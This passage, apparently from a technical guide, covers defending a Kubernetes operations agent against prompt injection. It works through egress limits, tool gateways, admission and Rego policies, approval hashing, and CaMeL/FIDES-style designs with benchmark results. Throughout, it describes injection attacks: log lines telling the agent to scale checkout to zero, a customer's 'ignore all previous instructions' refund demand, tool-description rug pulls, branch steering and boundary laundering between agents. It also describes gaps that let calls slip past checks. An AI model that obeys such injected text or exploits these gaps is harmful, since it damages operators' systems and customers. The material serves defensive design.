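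The three cloud providers also offer private connections to their model services, so an allowlist can include a private address. On Google's cloud, VPC Service Controls separately limit where data can go, even when a caller has valid credentials. This would help with the shared addresses that host-name rules can't distinguish.

### Permitted services that accept uploads

An agent that can use a storage service may be able to upload data to someone else's part of it. One of AWS's examples allows connections to `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` so that payment applications can use Amazon's S3 storage. The pattern matches every S3 bucket whose host name has that form, including any that an attacker creates.

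AWS advises against broad patterns such as `*.amazonaws.com` and suggests exact names such as `s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`. An exact name excludes Amazon's other services, but programs can still use it to reach many customers' buckets. Even a rule for one bucket's full name may not be enough, because buckets can share addresses and the network checks only the address. The temporary S3 keys described earlier don't prevent access to other buckets either, because an attacker's script can include the attacker's own key.

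A stronger control is to keep the storage service off the agent's allowlist and provide a tool that writes only to the team's bucket. Generated code then has to pass every file through the tool, which would be too slow for some data-analysis agents that process thousands of stored files. Teams running those agents could allow direct access from a sandbox that contains only data whose loss they could accept.

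The same problem applies to code repositories, ticket systems and any other site where visitors can post. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that denying egress by default also breaks tools that fetch documentation. A copy inside the cluster solves this for a few manuals, but someone has to keep it up to date. A sandbox without internet access also can't download libraries, so the team has to include common ones in the image or run an internal package server.

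### Code that leaves its pod

Pod policies stop applying if an attacker's code gets out of the pod's network. According to Cilium's *Threat Model*, this can happen after a container escape even if the attacker doesn't become root. Pod policies also don't apply to pods that an administrator has placed on the host's network. Policies for the host still apply, but Cilium records the traffic as coming from the node, so the team can't tell which pod sent it. An attacker with root on the node could interfere with Cilium itself.

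A team can also write policies for the host, but those policies have to allow everything the node needs, including image downloads and connections to the control plane. A firewall or proxy outside the node would still work after an attacker takes over the node, but the team would have to maintain another list.

### Checking that the limits work

A cluster can accept a network policy that does not have the effect its author intended. On EKS, Kubernetes accepts an ordinary network policy and a host-name policy with the same name in the same namespace, but the resulting rules may match neither policy. On GKE, traffic has to satisfy only one of the egress policies that apply to a pod, so an old policy that allows a wide address range can permit traffic that a careful list of host names would exclude. Some earlier GKE versions ignored a host-name policy completely if it specified `protocol: ALL`.

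None of these mistakes would stop the agent from working, so the team might not notice them. AWS recommends automated tests that confirm both that permitted connections succeed and that unauthorised ones fail. For the shop's agent, the team could run four attempts from the agent's own pod:

- Connect to a website that isn't on the list.
- Connect to the Kubernetes API server.
- Connect to 169.254.169.254, the address where Amazon's machines get their cloud credentials.
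- Look up a name that isn't on the list.

All four should fail. The tests need repeating whenever someone changes the policies, the network plug-in or the type of node. AWS also shows a cluster-wide rule that blocks the credentials address for every pod, and a team can't override that rule with a policy in its own namespace.

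## Checking every tool call before it takes effect

The network policy lets the shop's agent reach the cluster only through the tool gateway, but the log-line attack can still use that route. To block the attack, the gateway or another program has to read each request and check the number of copies against a rule.

### Complete mediation

The principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object and leave no way around the check. Podala Narasimha takes the principle from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computers, and applies it to agents. In his version, every action has to leave the agent's process through the tool gateway or the Kubernetes API server, where software authenticates the caller, checks the type of action and its arguments, and logs the call.

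Tool calls have to be checked outside the harness, because an attacker who takes over the harness can skip any check it makes. A gateway can do the checking, but if the agent's pod also has a Kubernetes token and a route to the API server, a script in the pod can call the API server directly. The tool servers therefore have to hold the credentials and refuse calls that don't come from the gateway.

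### Filtering prompts and answers

In a post, CNCF proposes putting a policy layer between the chat page and the model server to apply rules to both prompts and responses. It suggests existing products for this, including LiteLLM and Kong AI Gateway. CNCF argues that a model server should only load models and generate text, because mixing policy into it would make both harder to change.

This position suits problems in the text itself. In one of the post's examples, a user asks for a sample configuration file and the model's answer contains API keys. A filter on answers could remove the keys, but a tool gateway couldn't, because the model never called a tool.

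The policy layer can also inspect the tool calls in the model's replies, and CNCF planned to include tool restrictions in a sample implementation. A tool call is only text until the harness sends it, so deleting a forbidden call from the reply prevents a normally working harness from making it. But an attacker who runs code beside the harness can send the call without involving the model.

| | In front of the model | Between the agent and its tools |
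|---|---|---|
| What the check reads | Prompts and replies | The caller, the tool and its arguments |
| What it can stop | Secrets in an answer, known attack phrases | A forbidden tool or argument, whatever led the model to choose it |
| How an attacker gets past it | New wording, or a call sent without the model | A harmful call that the rules allow, or another route to the tool |

Filters also have to estimate whether text is malicious, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past most of them. A rule on the number of copies doesn't need that estimate.

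### What a managed service leaves to the customer

CNCF's post claims that teams using managed services, such as ChatGPT, Claude and most agent platforms, don't have to build these controls, and that the provider handles prompt filtering, content moderation and rate limits. None of these determines which tools an agent may use, although the post lists excessive agency as one of its four main risks. A provider also can't know that the shop's agent may scale checkout to five copies but not to zero.

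Google's managed platform leaves a good deal of security work to the developer, including part of the prompt filtering. In Google's tutorial *Build a Secure Agent with Model Armor and Identity*, the developer sets up the prompt filter, writes the code that sends inputs and outputs through it, and restricts the agent to a single customer-service dataset.

Google's Agent Gateway, which carries traffic between agents and tools, provides a place for these checks. Customers can use it to keep agents from reaching unauthorised endpoints, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*. *Introducing Agent Gateway ISV ecosystem for security and governance* (Verma and Katkade, 2026) describes its connections to other companies' security products.

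The same platform now has a policy engine that compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent and plain-language rules, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Someone still has to decide on the rules. Plain-language rules are easier to write than code, but software has to interpret them, so the result may be less predictable than a comparison with zero.

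CNCF's claim is fair for a chat service without tools, but a team with an agent still has to write its own tool permissions.

### One call through a tool gateway

An open-source example of a tool gateway is agentgateway, a Linux Foundation project that supports MCP and messages between agents. Suppose Lee, the engineer responsible for checkout, asks the shop's agent to deal with slow payments, and the model emits a call to scale checkout to five copies. In Podala Narasimha's design, the call then takes this route:

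1. The harness sends the call to the gateway with the agent's workload identity and Lee's token.
2. The gateway authenticates both and exchanges Lee's token for one that names Lee and the agent.
3. The gateway sends a decision request to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules. Open Policy Agent (OPA) and Cedar are two such engines.
4. The engine tells the gateway to allow the call, deny it or hold it for approval.
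5. If the engine allows the call, or an engineer approves it, the gateway forwards it to the Kubernetes tool server. That server uses its own credentials to call the API server, where RBAC and the admission rules apply.
6. The result returns through the gateway, which can limit its size, strip markup that often hides instructions and label its source.
7. The gateway logs the call and the decision, with an identifier that the team can use to find related entries in other logs.

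The decision request might look like this:

```json
{
  "agent": "ops-agent",
  "user": "lee@shop.example",
  "tool": "k8s_scale",
  "args": {
    "namespace": "prod-shop",
    "name": "checkout",
    "replicas": 5
  }
}
```

The identifier fills the gap in the audit log that the log-line attack exposed. If the prompt, the tool calls and the audit entry all carry the same identifier, an engineer can trace the change to the session and see which log lines the agent had read. The harness and the tool server must both pass the identifier on.

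Cleaning up the tool's result is a weaker measure. Podala Narasimha regards it as hygiene because the model may still follow instructions in text that the gateway has cleaned and labelled.

### Allowing any number except zero

A Kubernetes role can let the agent scale deployments with this rule:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  verbs: ["update", "patch"]
```

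RBAC Atlas' *Update Deployment Scale (Resource Abuse/DoS)*, an entry in a catalogue of risky permissions, rates this permission as high risk. Someone who holds it can reduce the number of copies of a service that are running, or increase it until the cluster runs out of resources.

A role can also list the individual deployments it applies to. If the agent never needs to scale checkout, the simplest protection is to leave checkout off the list. But a role has no field for the number of copies, which is in the request body, so it can't let the agent scale a deployment to any number except zero.

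Podala Narasimha uses two policies to stop agents from scaling a workload to zero copies. The gateway policy, written in OPA's language Rego, denies a call to `k8s_scale` if the number of copies is zero. The admission policy, a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, rejects an agent's change unless the number of copies is missing or greater than zero.

The duplication is deliberate. The gateway has information about the user and the session, and it can hold a call while someone decides. The API server has less context, but its rule should still apply if an attacker steals a token and calls the API directly.

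### A missing number and a missing caller

The admission policy accepts scale requests that omit the desired number of copies. Kubernetes' *Scale* marks the current number as a required field in a scale request's status, but doesn't mark the desired number as required. Debian's *V1ScaleSpec*, which documents the Python client for Kubernetes, labels the desired number optional, so a request can leave it out. Kubernetes is written in Go, where an integer without a value is zero, so such a request would probably scale the service to zero.

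An explicit zero might get through as well. *KEP-1929*, a Kubernetes proposal about default values, mentions that a common setting in the Kubernetes code can remove fields whose value is zero. If the API server did this before evaluating the rule, the rule would accept the request it should block. It's unclear from the documentation whether this happens to scale requests. A team can find out by trying to scale a test service to zero from an account that the rule covers.

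The policy also applies only to service accounts in the `agents` namespace. But agents in Podala Narasimha's architecture can't reach the API server, and the tool servers that call it for them run in another namespace. As printed, the rule would ignore every scaling request that arrives through the gateway. His description of the architecture does say that the policies should match both agents and tools, so the printed example seems to be incomplete. A version for the shop could cover both gaps:

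```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-scale-minimum
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: agents-and-tool-servers
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:') ||
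      request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:tool-servers:')
  validations:
  - expression: "has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0"
    message: "Agents must keep at least one copy running"
```

This rule rejects a missing number, so it should work whether or not the API server removes an explicit zero. It takes effect only after an administrator adds a binding that makes the API server deny violations. It would still miss requests that a tool server makes by impersonating a user.

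The gateway policy has a similar weakness because it looks only for the number zero. In Rego, the text `"0"` doesn't equal the number 0, and a missing value doesn't either. A hijacked agent could send one of these and hope that the tool server converts it to zero. Under the published policy an engineer would still have to approve the call in production, but might not notice anything odd about it. A stricter rule requires a valid number:

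```rego
valid_replicas if {
  is_number(input.args.replicas)
  input.args.replicas >= 1
}

deny contains "at least one copy must remain" if {
  input.tool == "k8s_scale"
  not valid_replicas
}
```

### Where the rules and the autonomy table disagree

Podala Narasimha also includes a table showing how much freedom agents should have in development, staging and production, but his example policies don't always match it. The comparison below assumes that the admission policy covers the caller.

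| Call | Gateway policy | Admission policy | Autonomy table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale to five copies in production | Hold for approval | Accept | Approval |
| Restart a deployment in staging | Deny | Accept | Notify someone |
| Restart a deployment in development | Deny | Accept | Automatic |
| Delete a deployment in development | Deny | Reject | Approval |

The gateway policy allows disruptive actions only in namespaces whose names start with `prod-`, and only with approval. It has no rule for other namespaces, so it denies disruptive actions there by default. The policy also can't express "notify", because its answers have fields only for allowing a call and requiring approval.

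These mismatches block useful work without exposing anything, but a careless fix could expose production. If someone let the agent act freely in any namespace whose name doesn't start with `prod-`, a production namespace called `checkout-live` would lose its protection. Listing the development namespaces and continuing to deny everything else would be safer.

Relying on the namespace argument can also lead the policy to allow a call it should block. Podala Narasimha's policy allows queries to Prometheus, a metrics database, if the call names a namespace that belongs to the agent. But the query text determines which metrics come back. Unless the tool server adds the namespace to the query, an agent could give its own namespace in the argument and request another team's metrics in the query. Admission rules don't prevent this because they don't apply to reads.

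### Other ways to change the number of copies

When someone runs `kubectl scale`, the request goes through the deployment's scale subresource, a separate API endpoint with its own small object. An admission rule that lists only deployments doesn't apply to it. Podala Narasimha's rule lists both deployments and the scale subresource. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* includes an example that limits the number of replicas but lists only deployments, so a team that copied it would leave scale requests unchecked.

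This has caused problems in practice. Red Hat's unresolved ticket *CAPI / MAPI MachineSet VAPs don't cover the scale subresource* describes how a user can run `kubectl scale` to get around rules for objects that set how many machines a cluster has. A controller later reverses the change, but the cluster may create or delete machines in the meantime. In Red Hat's support article *OPA Gatekeeper is not enforcing deployment replicas using oc or kubectl scale*, a user reports that the Gatekeeper policy engine failed to enforce a maximum number of deployment replicas.

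Kyverno, another policy engine, has a sample policy called *Restrict Scale* with separate rules for creating deployments and for scaling them. One rule applies only to a certain department's deployments. The scale object doesn't include the department, so Kyverno has to fetch the deployment from the API server first. As published, the sample only reports violations, and an administrator has to change a setting before it blocks anything.

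Autoscalers also set the number of copies. *Admission Webhooks*, by the Kubernetes autoscaler KEDA, recommends limits on KEDA's own objects and on Kubernetes' autoscalers, deployments and ReplicaSets. The shop's team could write a minimum for each of these, but it is easier to keep the agent's tools from changing autoscalers or the rest of the deployment. A tool that can edit the container image can stop checkout by naming an image that doesn't exist, without changing the number of copies.

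### Pinning tool descriptions

A tool call can pass every rule and still result from a malicious instruction in a tool description. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a team that approves another company's MCP server. Months later, the server changes its description to tell agents to read a secret and include it in a call to the server's own tool. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, calls this kind of change a rug pull.

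The gateway can detect the change by pinning the description:

1. When the team approves a server, the gateway computes a hash of each tool's description and input format and stores it.
2. Later, the gateway computes the hash again from what the server currently sends.
3. If the hashes differ, the gateway blocks the server until someone has reviewed the change.

The gateway also refuses to register a tool if its name is identical to, or easily confused with, the name of another server's tool. Otherwise a malicious server could offer its own `k8s_scale` and receive calls meant for the real one.

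A hash shows that a description hasn't changed since the team approved it. If the original contained a hidden instruction, the gateway will still accept it. The server can also change its behaviour without changing its description, for instance by returning malicious text in its results. Pinning the server's container image prevents this for servers that run in the team's cluster, but a vendor can change a hosted server at any time.

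Legitimate updates also change the hash, so even a spelling correction in a description blocks the server until someone reviews the change. Podala Narasimha notes that MCP has no standard for signing or versioning tool descriptions. With such a standard, a team could check who made a change, but the team would still have to read it.

### Approving one exact call

When the gateway holds a call for approval, it shows the reviewing engineer the requester's identity, the agent's reasons, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The agent's reasons come from the model, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent can write them. The engineer should base the decision on the arguments and the preview.

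An approval must apply only to the call the engineer saw. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could get approval to scale checkout to five copies and then send a call that scales it to zero. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments and gives it an expiry time. Before forwarding the call, the gateway recomputes the hash and compares it with the approved one. The gateway must put the arguments in a fixed order before hashing them, because reordering them would change the hash.

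This prevents an agent from using an approval for a different action, but not from repeating the same one. If the approval to restart checkout lasts 10 minutes, the agent might restart it several times. The gateway should therefore delete an approval after its first use. The hash also covers only the arguments, so if one of them names a container image as "latest", someone could replace that image after the engineer has approved the call.

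The number of requests also matters. If a 15-minute investigation made 30 tool calls and the gateway held them all for approval, an engineer would have to make a decision every 30 seconds and would soon approve calls without reading them.

Podala Narasimha reduces the number of approvals by sorting tools into those that observe, propose or act. Tools that only observe run automatically. A tool that proposes a change opens a pull request in the Git repository that holds the cluster's configuration, and another program applies the change after a person merges it. This gives the team a history of changes and a way to undo mistakes. Only tools that act directly on production need approval at the gateway.

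A pull request still needs someone to read it carefully, and a hijacked agent could propose a change whose harm is hard to spot. Waiting for a reviewer also prolongs an outage. Podala Narasimha suggests measuring how many approvals each incident needs and how long they take, but has no results yet.

### Google's $10,000 refund test

In August 2026, Google published a demonstration of checks that run outside the model. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that handles returns. The agent reads the customer's request, writes a Python script to calculate deductions, records the refund in a database and sends a receipt.

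The attacker is a customer with a damaged $149 order. The customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that prints the host's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. Saboo and Dong argue that a line in the system prompt forbidding excessive refunds wouldn't be a reliable defence. They put three controls outside the model instead:

- **Signed writes:** each agent signs its changes to the database with its own key, and the database checks the signature before accepting them.
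- **A sandbox:** generated code runs under gVisor without network access, with 64 MB of memory and a five-second limit.
- **A gateway:** fixed rules check prompts, replies and database commands.

The signature wouldn't stop the $10,000 refund, because a hijacked agent can still use its key and would sign the false amount. Signatures help when someone changes $149 to $10,000 directly in the database, since a later audit would find that the record no longer matches its signature.

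The sandbox runs the script in a new container without the host's environment variables, so the script would print nothing useful to the attacker.

That leaves the gateway to stop the refund. Its list of suspicious phrases, as printed in the post, doesn't match the attack the post describes. The list includes "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", but the attacker writes "ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000", so the prompt would reach the model. The post's test of a malicious prompt uses different wording, which does match the list.

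The gateway would still block the refund when the agent tried to record it, provided the command contained only the new amount, 10000.00. The rule for database commands rejects any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the text "149.00". But a hijacked agent could refund $10,000 and put "149.00" in a comment in the command, which would then pass. The rule would also reject a correct refund for an $80 order.

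The code is a simplified example, and Saboo and Dong don't report how many attacks it blocks. It does show why checking the action matters more than checking the prompt, since a small change in wording defeats the phrase list. A production rule would have to read the refund as a number, look up the order in the database and compare the two amounts. An even safer tool would accept only an order number and calculate the refund itself, so the agent couldn't choose the amount.

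### Time added by each check

Podala Narasimha hasn't measured how much delay his gateway adds or how many attacks it stops. If each check took about 40 milliseconds, as in Bodea and colleagues' tests of Omega, checking 30 tool calls would add 1.2 seconds to a 15-minute investigation, or about 0.1%. A gateway that contacts a separate policy engine might take longer, but the delay would probably still be negligible compared with the time spent on model calls.

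Omega's policies stopped the attacks that the researchers wrote them for, but that says little about harmful calls that nobody thought to forbid.

A policy engine can also fail. If the gateway then denies every call, the agent can't help during an outage that also affects the engine. If the gateway allows every call, an attacker has a reason to make the engine fail. Denying changes is safer for an agent in production, since engineers can still make repairs themselves.

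### Permitted calls that still do harm

Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy can forbid arguments known to be harmful but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. For example, the rule against scaling to zero still lets an attacker ask for one copy. If checkout normally runs 20 copies, most customers will probably still be unable to pay.

The team could add an admission rule that compares the new number with the old one and rejects any cut of more than half. The attacker could still use five calls to go from 20 copies to one, setting the number to 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1. The rule would allow all five because no single call cuts the number by more than half.

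A minimum for each service would work better. The Kubernetes documentation's example stores the limit in a separate object, so an administrator can change it without editing the rule. The shop could store a minimum of 12 copies for checkout the same way. Someone would have to raise the minimum as traffic grows, and lower it if the shop wants the agent to save money at night.

One restart may fix a service, but ten in a row can make the outage worse. With a record of earlier calls, the gateway can limit the number of changes to the same deployment within a set period. An admission rule that considers only the current request can't do this. Podala Narasimha also suggests stopping the agent and calling an engineer if a change doesn't improve the problem that triggered the alert. This requires the gateway to read the metrics, and a service may take several minutes to recover even after a good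 repair.

### Keeping the rules consistent

The shop's ban on scaling to zero now depends on a role, a gateway policy and an admission policy, each written in a different language and possibly maintained by a different team. If the platform team moves the tool servers to a new namespace, the admission policy stops matching their requests without an error. The gateway still denies calls to scale to zero, so nobody notices the failure until a bug or a mistaken edit lets one through.

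Podala Narasimha lists this drift as a remaining risk, and inconsistencies between his examples show how easily it occurs. Saboo and Dong recommend running automated tests of the gateway's rules whenever someone changes a prompt or a model. The same tests should run when someone changes a policy, and they should send each sample call to the gateway and the API server separately. A test that uses only the normal route would still pass if only one of the two rules worked.

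## Keeping untrusted content from steering the agent

The gateway's rules block only calls that someone has thought to forbid, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can still make any permitted call. Several designs try to prevent the hijacking by letting untrusted text supply values, such as the name of a failing service, but not choose the agent's actions. These designs don't have to recognise malicious text, so new wording doesn't defeat them the way it defeats a filter.

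### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent's work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

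Suppose Lee asks for a summary of checkout's recent errors:

1. The privileged model asks for the logs. The controller fetches them, stores them as `$VAR1` and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the logs to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to Lee.

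If a log line contains an instruction to scale checkout to zero, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't scale anything. The attacker can still falsify the summary or try to trick Lee. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. Any bug that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

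Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another gap, which Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to get the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the attacker gets the document even though the plan hasn't changed.

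### CaMeL step by step

DeepMind's CaMeL system closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Suppose Lee asks the agent to restart whichever service is named as the cause in checkout's error messages.

1. The privileged model, here called the planner, receives Lee's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python:

```python
logs = get_logs(service="checkout", minutes=30)
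culprit = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Which service do these errors blame?",
    logs,
    output_schema=ServiceName,
)
restart(culprit)
```

2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It fetches the logs and stores them without showing them to the planner.
3. The quarantined model reads the logs and returns a service name in the format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes tags for a value's sources and for who may read it. The interpreter derived `culprit` from `logs`, so `culprit` also counts as coming from the logs.
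5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that checks the arguments and their tags. The shop's policy might allow a restart without approval only if the service name came from the user. Here the name came from the logs, so the interpreter asks Lee first.

The attacker's sentence about scaling checkout has no effect, because the program contains no call to scale anything and the logs can't add one. The attacker can still make the quarantined model name the wrong service, so the policy is still necessary.

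Untrusted data can also affect which of the actions already written into the planner's program gets run. If the program restarts checkout after a timeout and rolls back the latest release after any other error, an attacker can trigger either action by faking the matching error. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. CaMeL doesn't prevent it, but a team can limit it by checking the policy for each branch.

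The interpreter also misses some dependencies. Suppose a program sets `target` to `cart`, then changes it to `checkout` if the logs contain `checkout`. If they don't, `target` stays `cart` and keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depended on the logs. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit *The LLMbda Calculus* with discovering this kind of flaw, which their own extension of CaMeL inherits.

CaMeL has a privacy benefit because the planner never receives tool results. The shop could use an outside provider's model as the planner and run a smaller quarantined model on its own server, so the logs would never leave the cluster.

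The main drawback for an operations agent is that the planner has to write the program before it sees any logs, so it would have to anticipate every step of an open-ended investigation like the ones Kale's agent carries out. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that frequent approval requests tire users.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model decide one step at a time. It uses information-flow control, in which each piece of data carries labels and software checks them before an action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter labels:

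readers of the result = readers of *x* ∩ readers of *y*

the result is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted

For example, if the operations and payments teams may read a log, and the operations and security teams may read an alert, only the operations team may read a summary of both.

The text the model works from also has a label. In the simplest version, one untrusted log line makes all of that text untrusted, along with every later tool call. A policy then blocks any of these calls that would change something important. This stops the log-line attack, but it also prevents the agent from repairing anything after it reads a log.

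FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted data in variables and leaving trusted data visible to the model. The shop's agent might see the time of each error, while the error messages stay in variables. The model can pass a variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also open the variable, but then its working text becomes untrusted and the policy blocks later changes to the cluster. If the model opens a variable unnecessarily, it may fail the task, but the attacker still can't make it change the cluster.

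A quarantined model can also return a restricted answer, such as yes or no. FIDES can include the answer's type in the label, so a policy can allow the planner to make changes even after it sees a yes or no. The attacker may control that answer, but it carries only one bit of information.

FIDES tracks data that the agent passes along directly. It doesn't fully hide secrets that affect the agent's choices, so someone who can see the order of the tool calls may learn something about those secrets.

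All of this depends on correct labels. For their tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A team running a real cluster doesn't have a list of future attacks, so it would have to work out who can write to every field its tools return, including pod names and annotations that look system-generated.

### Six patterns and what they forbid

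Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend agents that can do less. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns:

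| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Results of actions going back to the model | Trigger an unsuitable action from the fixed list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results changing the planned list of actions | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document using harmful tools or passing unchecked text to the next model | Make that model misjudge the document |
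| Dual LLM | The model with tools seeing untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted data changing the program after the model has written it | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt remaining in the model's context when it writes its reply | Put instructions in the data that the reply uses |

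CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute, and some of its developers also worked on this paper. The paper illustrates the patterns with ten case studies of possible designs but doesn't test them against attacks.

Map-reduce would suit the shop for counting errors. A separate model could read each log entry and answer only whether it shows a payment timeout, and an ordinary program would add up the answers. One malicious entry could change the count by only one. But an attacker who can write thousands of entries could make the total meaningless, so the team would need to limit how many entries it counts from each customer.

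### Task success and attack success

Researchers often test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table shows Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. The completion rates are simple averages across the four environments, and the attack counts exclude cases the researchers judged to be misclassified by the benchmark.

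| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 42% | 0 |
| Agent that hides all tool results, with policy checks | 46% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 50% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. With OpenAI's o1 model, the advantage grew to 16 points. But a team deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also compare it with the unprotected agent it already runs, and with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent completed 34 points more tasks than FIDES.

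FIDES caused many of the failures by design. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. In about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, the right actions depended on what the agent read, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An agent that investigates incidents is more like the banking agent than the office agent.

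DeepMind's researchers say that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it and nine other defences using attacks that adapt to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall, and they explain that rewording an injection doesn't get past it if its policies are correct. But it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. ROPE, a similar system, had a much smaller effect on completed tasks, but some of the same researchers developed it.

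They also found that attacks generally succeed more often when the user lets the agent choose its actions based on the content it reads, for example by asking it to complete everything on a to-do list. Asking an agent to investigate an alert and fix the cause gives it similar freedom.

AgentDojo's tasks may make these defences look more practical than they are. According to Ma and colleagues, the more open-ended tasks in the *AgentDyn* benchmark (2026) showed that simpler tests understate how often attacks succeed and how often defences block legitimate work.

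### Costs on newer models and use in production

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents complete together. With CaMeL in every agent, task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any security policies, so a system that enforced policies might complete fewer tasks.

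Most failures happened because an agent needed an extra step that its program didn't include. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the next program used it as if it were what had been requested. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because a planner can't look at a result before writing code to process it. For a cluster with dozens of tools, this would be a substantial but mostly one-time job.

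A writer from the security firm Sophos wrote in SC Media that no mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. The writer doesn't explain how they checked this, and the article covers only general-purpose products, so a company may have built something similar for its own use.

### A reader pod and a planner pod

Podala Narasimha adapts CaMeL's separation to Kubernetes with two agents in separate pods, each with its own identity. One agent, the reader, has read-only tools and no outside network access. The other, the planner, can propose changes through the tool gateway but never receives raw logs. When an alert comes in, the planner asks the reader to investigate and receives its "structured summary" as quoted data.

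A platform team can build this without a special interpreter. If an attacker runs code in the reader's pod, RBAC and network policies still apply, so the attacker can't scale checkout from there.

But the design loses CaMeL's main guarantee if the summary contains free text. The reader's summary might accurately include both the time errors began, 14:02, and an instruction from an operations note to scale checkout to zero. The attacker's instruction is then part of the planner's input when it chooses the next step. Marking the text as a quotation may not stop the planner from following it, just as delimiters failed against adaptive attacks. Podala Narasimha accepts that the planner might still propose the change and relies on the gateway and the admission rule to block it.

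Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack. The attack worked like this:

1. The database agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained an attacker's instruction to email them to an outside address.
2. The coordinating agent had a quarantined model summarise the records, without its own planner seeing them.
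3. The coordinating agent's program put the summary into its request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that whenever a tool returns untrusted data and users can ask an agent to pass results on, some request will put that data into another agent's instructions.

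Podala Narasimha's planner is more exposed than the notification agent, since it can change its plan every time it reads a summary. His reader also has tools, which CaMeL's quarantined model lacks. An attacker who hijacks the reader can choose which logs it reads and put private details from them in the summary. The reader can't send these details out, but the planner might copy them into a ticket.

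The pods also don't track where values came from, so when the planner sends a request to restart checkout, the gateway has no way to check whether the service name came from Lee or from a log line.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL to prevent boundary laundering. It splits each request between agents into a message and separate variables. The message contains instructions and must not depend on any tool's output. The variables hold untrusted values, which the receiving planner can use by name but can't read. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents, using 949 attack cases per model.

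| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

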